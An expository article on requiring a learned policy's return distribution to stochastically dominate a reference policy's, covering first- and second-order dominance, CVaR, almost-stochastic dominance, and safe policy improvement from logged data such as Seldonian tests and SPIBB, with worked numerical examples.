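# Requiring learned policies to stochastically dominate a reference policy

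## What does it mean for one policy to stochastically dominate another?

Stochastic dominance compares two uncertain quantities by their whole distributions instead of their averages. One quantity dominates another when, at every threshold, it is at least as likely to land above that threshold. Economists developed the idea for gambles and investments, where a higher average payout can come with a larger chance of ruin. The idea also suits machine learning, where a developer who trains a replacement for a system that works tolerably well wants some assurance that more than the average result has improved. Requiring the new system's results to dominate the old system's is one strict way to define that improvement.

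### Policies, returns and reward models

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, a policy is a decision rule that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. One run of the policy, called an episode, produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose total is the return. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

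The return is a random variable because both the policy's choice of actions and the environment's response to them can be random. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) also treats the reward for a fixed action in a fixed state as random. Each policy therefore has its own distribution of returns. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the mean of that distribution and does not constrain its shape.

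Developers compare the policy they are training, called the learned policy, with a fixed reference policy. For a controller or recommender system, the reference policy might be the version now in use. For a language model, it is usually the model before fine-tuning. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response (the action) given a prompt (the state). An episode can be as short as one prompt and one response, in which case the return is a single score.

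That score often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements, so that it predicts a score for any new response, and then fine-tune the language model to raise the score while keeping it close to the reference policy. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* that staying close preserves what the model gained in pre-training. The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is whatever the designers or users care about, so dominance on the proxy does not establish dominance on the true reward.

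### First-order dominance

Let X be the return of the learned policy and Y the return of the reference policy. Write F(z) for the probability that X is at most z, and G(z) for the probability that Y is at most z. These are the cumulative distribution functions of X and Y. Then X dominates Y in the first order when

F(z) ≤ G(z) for every z.

A low F(z) is good because it means a return of z or less is unlikely. The probability of a return above z is 1 − F(z), so the inequality is equivalent to the threshold condition that, for every z, the learned policy is at least as likely as the reference to score above z.

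Take a reference policy with three equally likely returns, 0, 4 and 8, and two candidates to replace it.

| | Worst third | Middle third | Best third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Policy A | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4.67 |
| Policy B | −2 | 8 | 10 | 5.33 |

Policy A dominates the reference because it is at least as likely to score above any given threshold. A always scores above 0, while the reference does so two times in three, and A scores above 4 two times in three, while the reference does so one time in three. Policy B has the highest mean of the three but does not dominate the reference. B scores below 0 a third of the time and the reference never does, so B fails the condition at every threshold from −2 up to 0, and failing at one is enough to rule out dominance.

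First-order dominance can also be defined with quantiles. The quantile function Q_X(p) gives, for each probability p, the smallest value that X stays at or below with probability at least p. Melnyk and colleagues say that X dominates Y if Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. For two equally long lists of equally likely returns, this means sorting both lists and comparing them position by position. In the table, A passes (1 against 0, 5 against 4, 8 against 8) and B fails at the lowest return.

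Economists tend to describe dominance in terms of utility. A utility function assigns each return a number for how much a decision-maker values it, and the function is non-decreasing if a higher return never counts as worse. X dominates Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every non-decreasing utility function. Wu and colleagues credit this result to Hadar and Russell (1969). It is the main reason dominance is attractive as a standard for safe replacement. The people affected by a system may disagree about how much worse a return of −2 is than a return of 0, but they will all accept a dominating policy as long as they judge by expected utility and agree that a higher return is never worse.

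The mean is one of these cases, since u(x) = x is non-decreasing and its expected value is the mean. A dominating policy therefore has a mean at least as high as the reference's. But a policy can have a mean at least that high without dominating the reference, as Policy B does.

The last form uses a coupling, which is a joint distribution for two random variables that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. X dominates Y exactly when some coupling exists under which X is never below Y. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) motivates the construction with reaction-time experiments. A psychologist can measure how long people take to find a target under each of two conditions, but can't measure both times in the same trial, so the data don't show how the two times are jointly distributed. The same is true of two policies' outcomes when each episode runs under only one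 policy, so their joint distribution has to be constructed rather than observed.

Suppose one die roll determines the outcomes of both policy A and the reference. On a 1 or 2, the reference gets 0 and A gets 1; on a 3 or 4, they get 4 and 5; on a 5 or 6, both get 8. Each policy keeps its own distribution, and A is never behind. If each policy rolled its own die, A would be behind a third of the time, for instance with a 1 against an 8. Dominance requires only that A is never behind under at least one coupling, or way of pairing the two policies' outcomes. Almost no pair of policies would satisfy this under every coupling.

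### Why the four forms agree

Colonius states a fact that links distribution functions to quantiles, namely that F(x) ≥ p if and only if Q_X(p) ≤ x. Suppose that F is nowhere above G, and let x = Q_X(p). Then F(x) ≥ p, so G(x) ≥ p, and by the same fact Q_Y(p) ≤ x. The quantile of Y is therefore no higher than the quantile of X at any p.

To construct a coupling from the quantile functions, draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and set X′ = Q_X(U) and Y′ = Q_Y(U). Then X′ has the distribution of X and Y′ has the distribution of Y. Because both use the same U and Q_X is never below Q_Y, X′ is never below Y′. This is called the quantile coupling, and the die above is an example.

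The utility condition follows easily from the coupling. If X′ is never below Y′, then u(X′) is never below u(Y′) for any non-decreasing u, so the average of u(X′) is at least the average of u(Y′).

Conversely, if every decision-maker with a non-decreasing utility function accepts the learned policy, then the distribution functions must satisfy the dominance condition. Suppose they did not, so that at some threshold z the reference is more likely than the learned policy to score above z. A person with utility 1 above z and 0 elsewhere has a non-decreasing utility function, and their expected utility is the probability of scoring above z. They would therefore prefer the reference, which contradicts the assumption that every such decision-maker accepts the learned policy. Wolitzky makes the same argument in *Comparing Risky Prospects*, lecture slides from a microeconomics course at MIT, using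 a consumer who wants at least x dollars and has no use for more.

The slides also give a more intuitive version of the coupling argument. Imagine that someone is due a payment of x whenever the reference yields x, but receives Q_X(G(x)) instead. If X dominates Y, the new payment is never smaller than x, and the payments follow the distribution of X. (This works as written when G has no jumps. Where G jumps, the construction also needs the uniform draw U.) In terms of the distribution of returns, replacing the reference with a dominating policy is therefore like keeping the reference and sometimes adding a bonus.

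The quantile coupling can also show that X does not dominate Y. Soo (2015), in *A monotone isomorphism theorem*, notes that it keeps X at or above Y exactly when X dominates Y. So if it puts X below Y with positive probability, no other coupling can keep X at or above Y. When X does dominate Y, other couplings can work too. Suppose the reference policy returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the learned policy returns 1 or 2 with equal chance. The quantile coupling matches 0 with 1 and 1 with 2, so every case gains one point. Matching 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 also works, but half the cases gain two points and the other half stay the same. This second coupling makes X and Y equal as often as any coupling could. Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, proves that whenever X dominates Y, some coupling does this while keeping X at or above Y.

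Probabilists usually call the equivalence of dominance and coupling Strassen's theorem. Lindvall considers the name formally misleading, since Strassen's 1965 paper mentions the result only briefly, as one application of something more general. That generality matters when outcomes are not single numbers. Suppose each response gets two scores, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A response with scores (3, 1) is then neither above nor below one with scores (1, 3), so there is no single sorted list from which to read off quantiles, and the short proof above no longer works. The theorem still supplies a coupling if dominance is defined as a higher average for every function that increases with the ordering. Returns are single numbers, so this difficulty does not arise for them.

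### Second-order dominance and CVaR

Under first-order dominance, better low returns cannot make up for worse high returns. For example, if one policy returns 3 or 5 with equal chance and another returns 0 or 8 with equal chance, both have a mean of 4. Most cautious people would choose the first, but it does not first-order dominate the second, because it never returns more than 5, while the second returns 8 half the time.

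X second-order dominates Y when every decision-maker with a non-decreasing and concave utility function weakly prefers X. Concave means that each further unit of return adds no more utility than the one before it, which is how economists model risk aversion. These functions are a subset of the non-decreasing ones, so second-order dominance is a weaker condition than first-order dominance and is implied by it.

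Second-order dominance has an equivalent definition in terms of expected shortfall. The shortfall of X is the amount by which it falls below a target η, or zero if it reaches the target. Cen and colleagues write the expected shortfall as the area under the distribution function up to η. X dominates Y in the second order when its expected shortfall is no larger than Y's at every target. For a target of 5, the policy {3, 5} falls short by 2 half the time, an average of 1, and {0, 8} falls short by 5 half the time, an average of 2.5. At a target of 8 both averages are 4, and they are equal at every higher target. The average for {3, 5} is never the larger of the two, so {3, 5} dominates {0, 8}.

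A third description is based on turning the better gamble into the worse one. When {3, 5} yields 3, we replace the 3 with a lottery that pays 0 with probability 5/8 and 8 with probability 3/8, which averages 3. When it yields 5, we swap the two probabilities, so the lottery averages 5. The result is 0 or 8 with equal chance. This change only adds noise with an average of zero, and economists call it a mean-preserving spread. Wolitzky's slides show that in the general case one may also have to lower some outcomes before adding the noise.

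Second-order dominance can also be described in terms of the worst cases. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome in a given worst fraction of cases. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when X's CVaR is at least as high as Y's at every fraction. For example, {3, 5} averages 3 in its worst half, and {0, 8} averages 0. In the worst three quarters, the averages are about 3.67 and 2.67, and over all cases both are 4. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński developed this quantile version of the order in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* and used it to show that several tail-based risk measures are consistent with it. Much of the literature, including Cen and colleagues, states CVaR for losses, so the bad tail is the upper one and a lower value is better.

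### Policies that neither order can rank

Both orders are partial, so in many pairs of policies neither dominates the other. This is true of policy B and the reference, because the reference is ahead at the bottom of the distribution and B is ahead higher up. Second-order dominance does not rank them either, because B does worse in its worst third of outcomes and the reference has the lower mean. Wolitzky warns in his slides that most distributions are unranked in this way and that this is to some extent unavoidable. If X fails to dominate Y in the first order, someone who prefers more to less prefers Y. A failed test therefore means that the choice depends on whose utility function counts, and it is no evidence that the reference is the better policy.

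Stochastic dominance is a partial order, which is a problem for training because, as Cen and colleagues point out, there may be no policy that dominates all the others. Under mild conditions on the set of policies, there is at least one policy that no other strictly dominates, but there may be many.

A fixed reference makes the problem easier to pose, because one can look for the policy with the highest mean among those that dominate the reference. That set is never empty as long as the reference is itself a candidate, since every policy weakly dominates itself. Cen and colleagues object that this procedure does not distinguish between two candidates with equal means, even when one dominates the other. This objection applies only to second-order dominance, under which {3, 5} dominates {0, 8} although both have a mean of 4. Under first-order dominance, if two returns have the same finite mean,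 one can dominate the other only if their distributions are identical, because a return whose quantiles are never lower and sometimes higher would have a higher mean.

Replacing the yes-or-no test with a number, called a dominance violation, also helps because training can push it towards zero. Cen and colleagues use the largest amount by which the learned policy's distribution function exceeds the reference's. For policy B that is 1/3, the probability of landing below 0. Wu and colleagues instead add up the excess over all thresholds, so B's violation is 1/3 times the distance from −2 to 0, which gives 2/3. Policy A's violation is zero by both measures. If B's worst return fell to −200, the largest gap would stay at 1/3, but the total would grow a hundredfold.

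### Three comparisons that share the name

Papers on dominance do not all compare the same two distributions, and a result about one comparison does not carry over to another.

The examples above compare the distributions of returns that the learned policy and the reference policy produce on the same kind of task. The learned policy dominates if its returns are at least as high at every quantile. This sense of dominance is the closest to the idea of a safe replacement.

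Researchers also compare policies by cost, a score for harm that is kept separate from the reward for helpfulness. Lower cost is better, so the inequality reverses, and the learned policy's cost must be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile. As a constraint on fine-tuning, this requirement limits harm while the training objective raises helpfulness. The constraint alone does not require any helpfulness, and a model that refused every request might easily satisfy it.

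In preference data, dominance can hold between the responses people chose and those they rejected. Melnyk and colleagues fine-tune a language model so that the log ratios of the chosen responses dominate those of the rejected ones. A response's log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the learned policy to its probability under the reference. Both distributions therefore involve the same learned policy, and the reference appears only as the divisor. For paired data, they instead measure how strongly each model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and train the learned policy so that its distribution of this measure dominates the reference's. This comparison still uses only the probabilities that the two models assign to responses already in the dataset, so the learned policy could pass it and still write new responses that score lower than the reference's.

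## What does dominance protect that a higher average does not, and what does it cost?

A developer who knows only that a new policy has a higher average return does not know how often it does badly, or how badly. Dominance limits both relative to the reference. As the first section showed, a dominating policy has at least the reference's mean and at least its chance of clearing any threshold. Its CVaR is also at least as high at every fraction. For example, the average over the worst tenth of cases is the average of the quantiles from 0 to 0.1. None of those quantiles is below the reference's, so their average isn't either. The developer does not have to decide beforehand which threshold or fraction matters, which is useful when nobody has yet listed the failures that could occur.

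The overseer (whoever decides whether the new policy replaces the old one) also does not have to choose an attitude to risk, because cautious and risk-seeking overseers would both accept a dominating policy.

Dominance also still holds after any rescaling of the reward that never reverses the order of two outcomes, as del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán point out in *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (2018). Such a rescaling can reverse a comparison of averages. Policy B in the first section returned −2, 8 or 10 with equal chance, and its reference returned 0, 4 or 8. If we multiply every negative return by ten, B's mean drops from 5.33 to −0.67 while the reference's stays at 4. Policy A, which returned 1, 5 or 8, still dominates the reference. This matters for reward-model scores, whose units rarely have a clear meaning, but it does not help if the reward ranks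 outcomes wrongly.

### A candidate with twice the mean that fails

Suppose the reference returns 0 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise, and a candidate returns −0.1 with probability 0.01 and 20 otherwise. The candidate's mean is 19.799, about twice the reference's 9.9. It fails first-order dominance because it has a 1% chance of scoring below 0, and the reference never does. It also fails second-order dominance, which requires its CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, to be at least as high as the reference's at every fraction. The candidate's CVaR is higher at every fraction above 1.01%, but its worst 1% of episodes average −0.1, compared with 0 for the reference.

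If a developer ran the candidate in one episode out of a thousand and the reference in the rest, the mixture would still fail both tests, because returns below 0 would occur with probability 0.00001. Raising the candidate's worst return by 0.1 would make it dominate the reference. The requirement can therefore halve the achievable mean or barely reduce it, depending on whether training finds that change.

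Failures of this sort are common. Del Barrio and colleagues note that one normal distribution dominates another only if the two have the same standard deviation. A normal distribution with mean 116 and standard deviation 20 does not dominate one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, because it is lower in about the bottom 5% of quantiles. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, call exact dominance "often too demanding" and give the example of a fixed benchmark. If the reference always returns 10, any policy that ever returns less than 10 fails, however high its other returns are.

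First-order dominance can also fail at the top of the distribution. If the reference returned 21 once in a million episodes, even the repaired candidate, which never returns more than 20, would no longer dominate it.

This fragility makes strict dominance hard to confirm from data. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, explain that, without assumptions about the shape of the distributions, a test for dominance with a false positive rate of at most 5% can do no better than one that ignores the data and reports dominance at random 5% of the time. This is because any pair of distributions in which one dominates can be altered by an arbitrarily small amount so that neither does, for example by adding a disaster too rare to have appeared in the sample.

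### Why the reference always passes

Every policy weakly dominates itself, so at least one policy will meet the requirement as long as the learner can represent the reference. Fine-tuning usually starts from the reference, which already meets the requirement.

Dominance thus rules out harm, as measured by the return, but does not require improvement, so a learner that simply kept the reference policy would satisfy it. Developers have to pair it with an objective, such as maximizing the mean. Even then, if the only choices are the two policies in the example, the overseer must keep the reference and give up 9.899 in mean return to avoid losing 0.1 in one episode out of a hundred.

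The reference policy is certain to pass a test of dominance over itself only if the test compares true distributions rather than samples. Del Barrio and colleagues (2018) recall an old result about two samples of n values from the same continuous distribution. If both samples are sorted and compared position by position, the number of positions at which the first has the larger value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. A hundred new episodes of the reference would therefore dominate a hundred earlier ones with probability 1/101. Francis Galton used this kind of count in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15. He found that one sample had the larger value at 13 of the 15 positions and concluded that the samples differed, but if both came from the same distribution, that sample would be larger at 13 or more positions with probability 3/16.

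### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance, which requires only risk-averse overseers to agree, keeps the guarantees on the mean and on CVaR but loses the one on thresholds. It also loses much of the protection against rescaling. In the first section, a policy that returned 3 or 5 with equal chance dominated one that returned 0 or 8 in this weaker sense. Squaring those returns preserves their order, but the first policy then averages 17 and the second 32, so the first no longer dominates. Second-order dominance is guaranteed to survive only rescalings that are both increasing and concave.

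Under the weaker second order, the repaired candidate does dominate the reference with the rare return of 21. The original candidate still does not dominate its reference, because its worst return is −0.1. Some risk-averse utility functions put nearly all their weight on the lowest returns, so neither order allows the worst possible return to fall at all.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy proposed another relaxation in 2002, which they called almost stochastic dominance. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, define it with a violation ratio. With F for the candidate's distribution function and G for the reference's, the first-order ratio is

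ε = (area between F and G where F is above G) / (total area between F and G).

A ratio of 0 means strict dominance, and a ratio below ½ means the candidate has the higher mean. The developer chooses a tolerance between 0 and ½, such as 0.05. In the example, the candidate is worse by 0.1 across 1% of the quantiles, an area of 0.001, and better by 10 across the other 99%, an area of 9.9. The ratio is 0.001/9.901, or about 0.0001, which is well below 0.05, so the candidate passes.

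Müller and Wiesel divide the area of loss by the area of gain and call the result γ, which here is 0.001/9.9, or 1/9,900. In their account, a candidate passes at level γ exactly when it is weakly preferred by everyone whose marginal utility, the value of one more unit of return, stays between γ and 1. This limits how much more a person can value a unit at one level of return than at another. To reject the candidate, an overseer would have to value a unit of return just below 0 more than 9,900 times as much as a unit between 10 and 20. The condition ranges from strict dominance at γ = 0 to a comparison of means at γ = 1.

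Müller and Wiesel compared sunshine in Rome and in Siegen, a German city, using 24 hourly measurements for each day. Rome is sunnier on average, but it did not strictly dominate Siegen in any year from 2004 to 2024. The smallest γ at which Rome dominated was between 0.11 and 0.16, so people who value no unit of sunshine more than about six times as much as any other agree that Rome is better.

Unlike dominance, almost dominance sets no fixed limit on how bad the worst outcomes can be, because it limits losses only in proportion to gains. If the candidate returned 1,000 instead of 20 in its good episodes, the tolerance it just met before would allow its worst return to fall to −9.9. Almost dominance also lacks dominance's protection against rescaling. Del Barrio and colleagues show that Leshno and Levy's ratio stays the same only under linear changes of scale. Multiplying only the negative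 returns by 10,000 would raise the candidate's ratio from 0.0001 to just over ½ and bring its mean below the reference's.

In their 2017 paper, del Barrio and colleagues build a similar ratio from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For single numbers, matching equal quantiles minimizes the average squared distance moved. Their ratio adds up the squared gaps between matched quantiles where the candidate is behind and divides by the sum of all the squared gaps. Their 2018 paper offers a simpler measure, the share of quantiles at which the candidate is behind. This share stays the same under every strictly increasing rescaling but does not reflect the size of the losses. The table shows all three measures for the example and for two versions of it with a lower worst return.

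| Candidate's worst return | −0.1 | −10 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's mean | 19.80 | 19.70 | 18.80 |
| Share of quantiles behind | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leshno and Levy's ratio | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Squared ratio | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Squaring lowers the ratio when losses are small and raises it sharply when they are large. With a worst return of −100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the candidate would pass on Leshno and Levy's ratio but fail on the squared one.

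The squared ratio has a drawback when developers replace policies repeatedly. Müller and Wiesel show that a fixed tolerance on it need not be transitive, so policy C can pass against B, and B against A, while C fails against A. Leshno and Levy's first-order version does not have this problem. The squared ratio is still useful as a measure of distance from dominance, and *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends it to language models scored on several metrics at once.

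Samples can provide statistical evidence for almost dominance, but not for strict dominance. In one simulation by del Barrio and colleagues, the true squared ratio was 0.01. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, their test correctly put the ratio below 0.05 in about 93% of runs.

### Penalizing the violation

A developer can also replace the dominance requirement with a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the violation from the training objective. If the violation is measured as the average shortfall across quantiles, it is 0.001 in the example, and training still favours the candidate unless the multiple exceeds 9,899. The multiple sets how much mean return is needed to offset a given violation, so dominance is guaranteed only if the violation reaches zero.

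Melnyk and colleagues, who use a penalty of this kind to fine-tune language models, discuss how three versions can go wrong:

- Counting the quantiles that fail gives gradient-based training no signal to shrink a large violation, and the resulting policy may be risky if full dominance is out of reach.
- Averaging the shortfalls pushes as hard on small violations as on large ones. When dominance is impossible, it tends to concentrate the violation in a few quantiles.
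- Averaging the squared shortfalls pushes less and less as the violation shrinks. Training could end with a policy that is slightly worse than the reference at some quantiles and better at none.

### The dispute over strictness

Cen and colleagues defend dominance against the common practice of scoring a policy by its mean minus a multiple of some risk measure. They consider the measure and multiple to be usually chosen ad hoc, and they note that a policy that is efficient by such a score can still be dominated. For example, a policy that returns 1 or 3 with equal chance dominates one that always returns 1, but the mean minus twice the variance is 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. Del Barrio and colleagues call the stochastic order the "gold standard" for comparing two samples, but concede that it is often too strong to guarantee.

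Almost dominance assumes that some utility functions should not be able to block a candidate, and Baíllo and colleagues describe it as removing "extreme or pathological" ones from the comparison. Whether the overseer who rejects the candidate over a loss of 0.1 is unreasonable depends on what a return below 0 means. If returns are small sums of money, it is absurd to value one unit 9,900 times as much as another. If a return below 0 means that a robot has hit someone, a utility function that drops sharply at 0 is sensible. But an overseer who can tell these cases apart already knows part of the utility function, and dominance was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

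The other complaint is that dominance leaves too many pairs of policies unranked. A developer who keeps the reference whenever neither policy dominates is adding a separate rule that puts the burden of proof on the new policy. That rule is easy to defend when the reference works tolerably well and its failures are familiar, but harder when the reference does serious harm, because rejecting a new policy for a slightly worse tail can leave a much larger harm in place.

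## Can dominance over the old policy be certified from logged data?

A developer who knows both return distributions can easily check dominance. Often, though, the developer has only a fixed log of episodes from the reference policy and has to judge the learned policy before anyone runs it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) argue for caution in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* because a bad update can do damage for a long time. Some systems run on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical trials the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

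Most research on this problem concerns a weaker guarantee than dominance, called safe policy improvement. The learned policy's expected return must be at least the reference's with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the developer will accept. The probability is over the logs that could have been collected, since a different log would have led to a different learned policy. The reference is usually the policy that produced the log.

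### Testing a candidate on held-out episodes

Episodes from one policy can be used to evaluate another if both sometimes take the same actions. Importance weighting multiplies each logged return by the ratio of the episode's probability under the learned policy to its probability under the reference. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and only the action probabilities remain. If the reference took two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the learned policy would have taken them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.5/0.5) = 1.6. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the learned policy's expected return, provided the reference has some chance of taking every action the learned policy might take.

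Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built a safety test on this estimate in 2015. As Laroche and colleagues describe it, the developer splits the log in two and trains a policy on the first part. The developer then mixes that policy with the reference in several proportions, from all learned to all reference. Using the second part, the developer computes a lower confidence bound on each mixture's expected return and selects the mixture with the highest bound. Mixing helps because a policy close to the reference has weights close to 1, which makes its estimate less noisy.

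Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalized the idea into what they call the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer must supply an algorithm a that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the dataset, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For reinforcement learning, they define g as the reference's expected score minus the learned policy's, on a score that the user chooses. Returning the reference always satisfies the constraint, because g is then zero. Some later versions instead return "No Solution Found" when the data are insufficient, among them the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which tests a language model's expected harmfulness.

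Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal and the reward penalizes dangerously low blood sugar. Despite this penalty, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It found improvements with three to six months of simulated data.

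### Comparing both policies in the same environment

Safety tests can be so cautious that they reject good policies. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, traced one cause to how the usual test handles uncertainty. They estimate a model of the environment from the log and bound its error for each action in each state, which gives a set of possible environments. The usual test compares the learned policy's expected return in its worst environment from this set with the reference's in its best. When the set is large, even the reference can fail this test against itself.

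In their example, there are two possible environments. The reference has an expected return of 10 in one and −10 in the other, while the optimal policy has 11 and −9. The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the optimal policy, although it is better by 1 in both environments. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the policies in the same environment and look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_ref, ξ)],

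where ρ is the expected return, ξ is an environment from the set, and π_ref is the reference. The reference scores zero on this criterion, so the best policy scores at least zero and is safe if the true environment belongs to the set.

The solution may have to choose randomly between actions. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the reference in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average gain of ½ in either environment.

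Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. One approximation assumes that the model has no error for the actions the reference takes. In a simulated grid representing customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, this method reliably improved on the reference and did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption is very restrictive. If the reference has some chance of taking each action, the assumption removes all the model's error, and the method becomes ordinary optimization in the estimated environment.

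### Copying the reference where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the learned policy must take it there with the same probability as the reference policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

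| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Enough data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference's probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SPIBB | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Looser variant | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate but too little data to support it, so its probability stays at 0.2. The looser variant can reduce the probability of a rarely observed action but cannot increase it.

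For the strict version, the authors prove that the learned policy's expected return falls short of the reference's by at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V a limit on the size of the return, and γ the discount factor. The formula is far too loose to guarantee anything in the paper's own experiments. One of them uses a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, returns between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million logged observations of each action that SPIBB is free to change. The looser variant has no such theorem, so the evidence that either version works in practice comes from experiments.

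In the grid experiment, the reference policy had an expected return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Each of 100,000 runs drew new datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes, trained policies on them and computed the policies' expected returns. Ordinary learning from the log beat the reference on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The reference took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of each, and a lucky example could make a poor action look good.

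The looser variant of SPIBB outperformed the reference even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs. The strict version did too, except for slight losses when N was low and the dataset had only 10 episodes. A competing method, which penalizes rarely observed actions, matched SPIBB's average but had some disastrous runs on small datasets. It also worked well only with a penalty near 0.003, since 0.002 had almost no effect and 0.004 kept the policy away from the goal. The 2015 test was nearly safe, but the setting judged best for it corresponds to a nominal confidence of only 10%.

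In randomly generated environments with a good reference policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Safety here allows a modest loss, because the SPIBB theorem guarantees only approximate safety. When the reference was poor, ordinary learning was also safe and achieved higher returns on small datasets, where SPIBB kept too much of the reference's behaviour.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also combines SPIBB with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and tests it on a simulated helicopter. The experiment used 20 datasets of each size, with 15 training runs on each dataset. The ordinary network did worse than the reference on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version beat the reference on average when N was at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs when N was at least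 8.

### Bad datasets and bad episodes

These worst-case figures are CVaR values over runs of the whole experiment, not over episodes. Laroche and colleagues score each run by the average performance of the policy it produced, then average the scores of the worst runs. In the grid experiment, runs differ in their dataset. In the random environments, they also differ in the environment and the reference policy, and in the helicopter task, they also differ in the randomness of training.

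Suppose one training method always produces a policy that returns 0 in 1% of episodes and 10 in the rest. Every run has an expected return of 9.9, so the average over the worst 1% of runs is also 9.9. In 99% of runs, a second method produces a policy that always returns 10, and in the other 1% it produces one that always returns 0. Its average over the worst 1% of runs is 0. Before training, a user's chance of a zero return is 1% under either method. Under the first method this is episode risk, since a small share of episodes fail whatever the log contains, while under the second it is dataset risk, since an unlucky log makes the system fail for every user.

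More data reduces dataset risk but not necessarily episode risk. SPIBB maximizes expected return among the policies it allows, so with enough data it will switch to an action with a higher mean return even if its tail is worse. Its results are good evidence about dataset risk but almost no evidence about whether the learned policy's returns dominate the reference's. To cover both risks, a certificate of dominance must hold for most possible logs and concern the full distribution of returns over episodes.

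### What 1,000 episodes of each policy can certify

Suppose first that the developer can run both policies and record 1,000 returns from each. The observed share of returns at or below z estimates F(z) for the learned policy and G(z) for the reference. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts a band around each estimate that contains the entire true distribution function with probability at least 1 − δ. The half-width of the band for n episodes is

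√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

which is about 0.043 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

To certify that F(z) ≤ G(z) at a given threshold, the top of the learned policy's band must be no higher than the bottom of the reference's, so the two estimates must differ by at least 0.086. (Two 95% bands hold together with a probability of only about 90%. For 95% overall, the necessary gap is about 0.094.)

The learned policy's estimate cannot be below zero, so the reference's must be at least 0.086. The developer therefore cannot certify dominance at a threshold if fewer than 8.6% of the reference's episodes score at or below it, even if none of the learned policy's do. The developer also cannot certify dominance at a high threshold if fewer than 8.6% of the learned policy's episodes score above it.

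| Episodes per policy | Half-width of each band | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Even when the learned policy is much better than the reference, logged data can leave dominance uncertified in the tails. Suppose the reference's returns are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the learned policy's are normal with mean 110 and the same standard deviation, so the learned policy dominates. If the sample frequencies match the true probabilities, 1,000 episodes from each policy are enough to certify dominance only between returns of about 87 and 123. The worst 10% or so of the reference's episodes fall below 87, and dominance was supposed to protect against outcomes of that kind.

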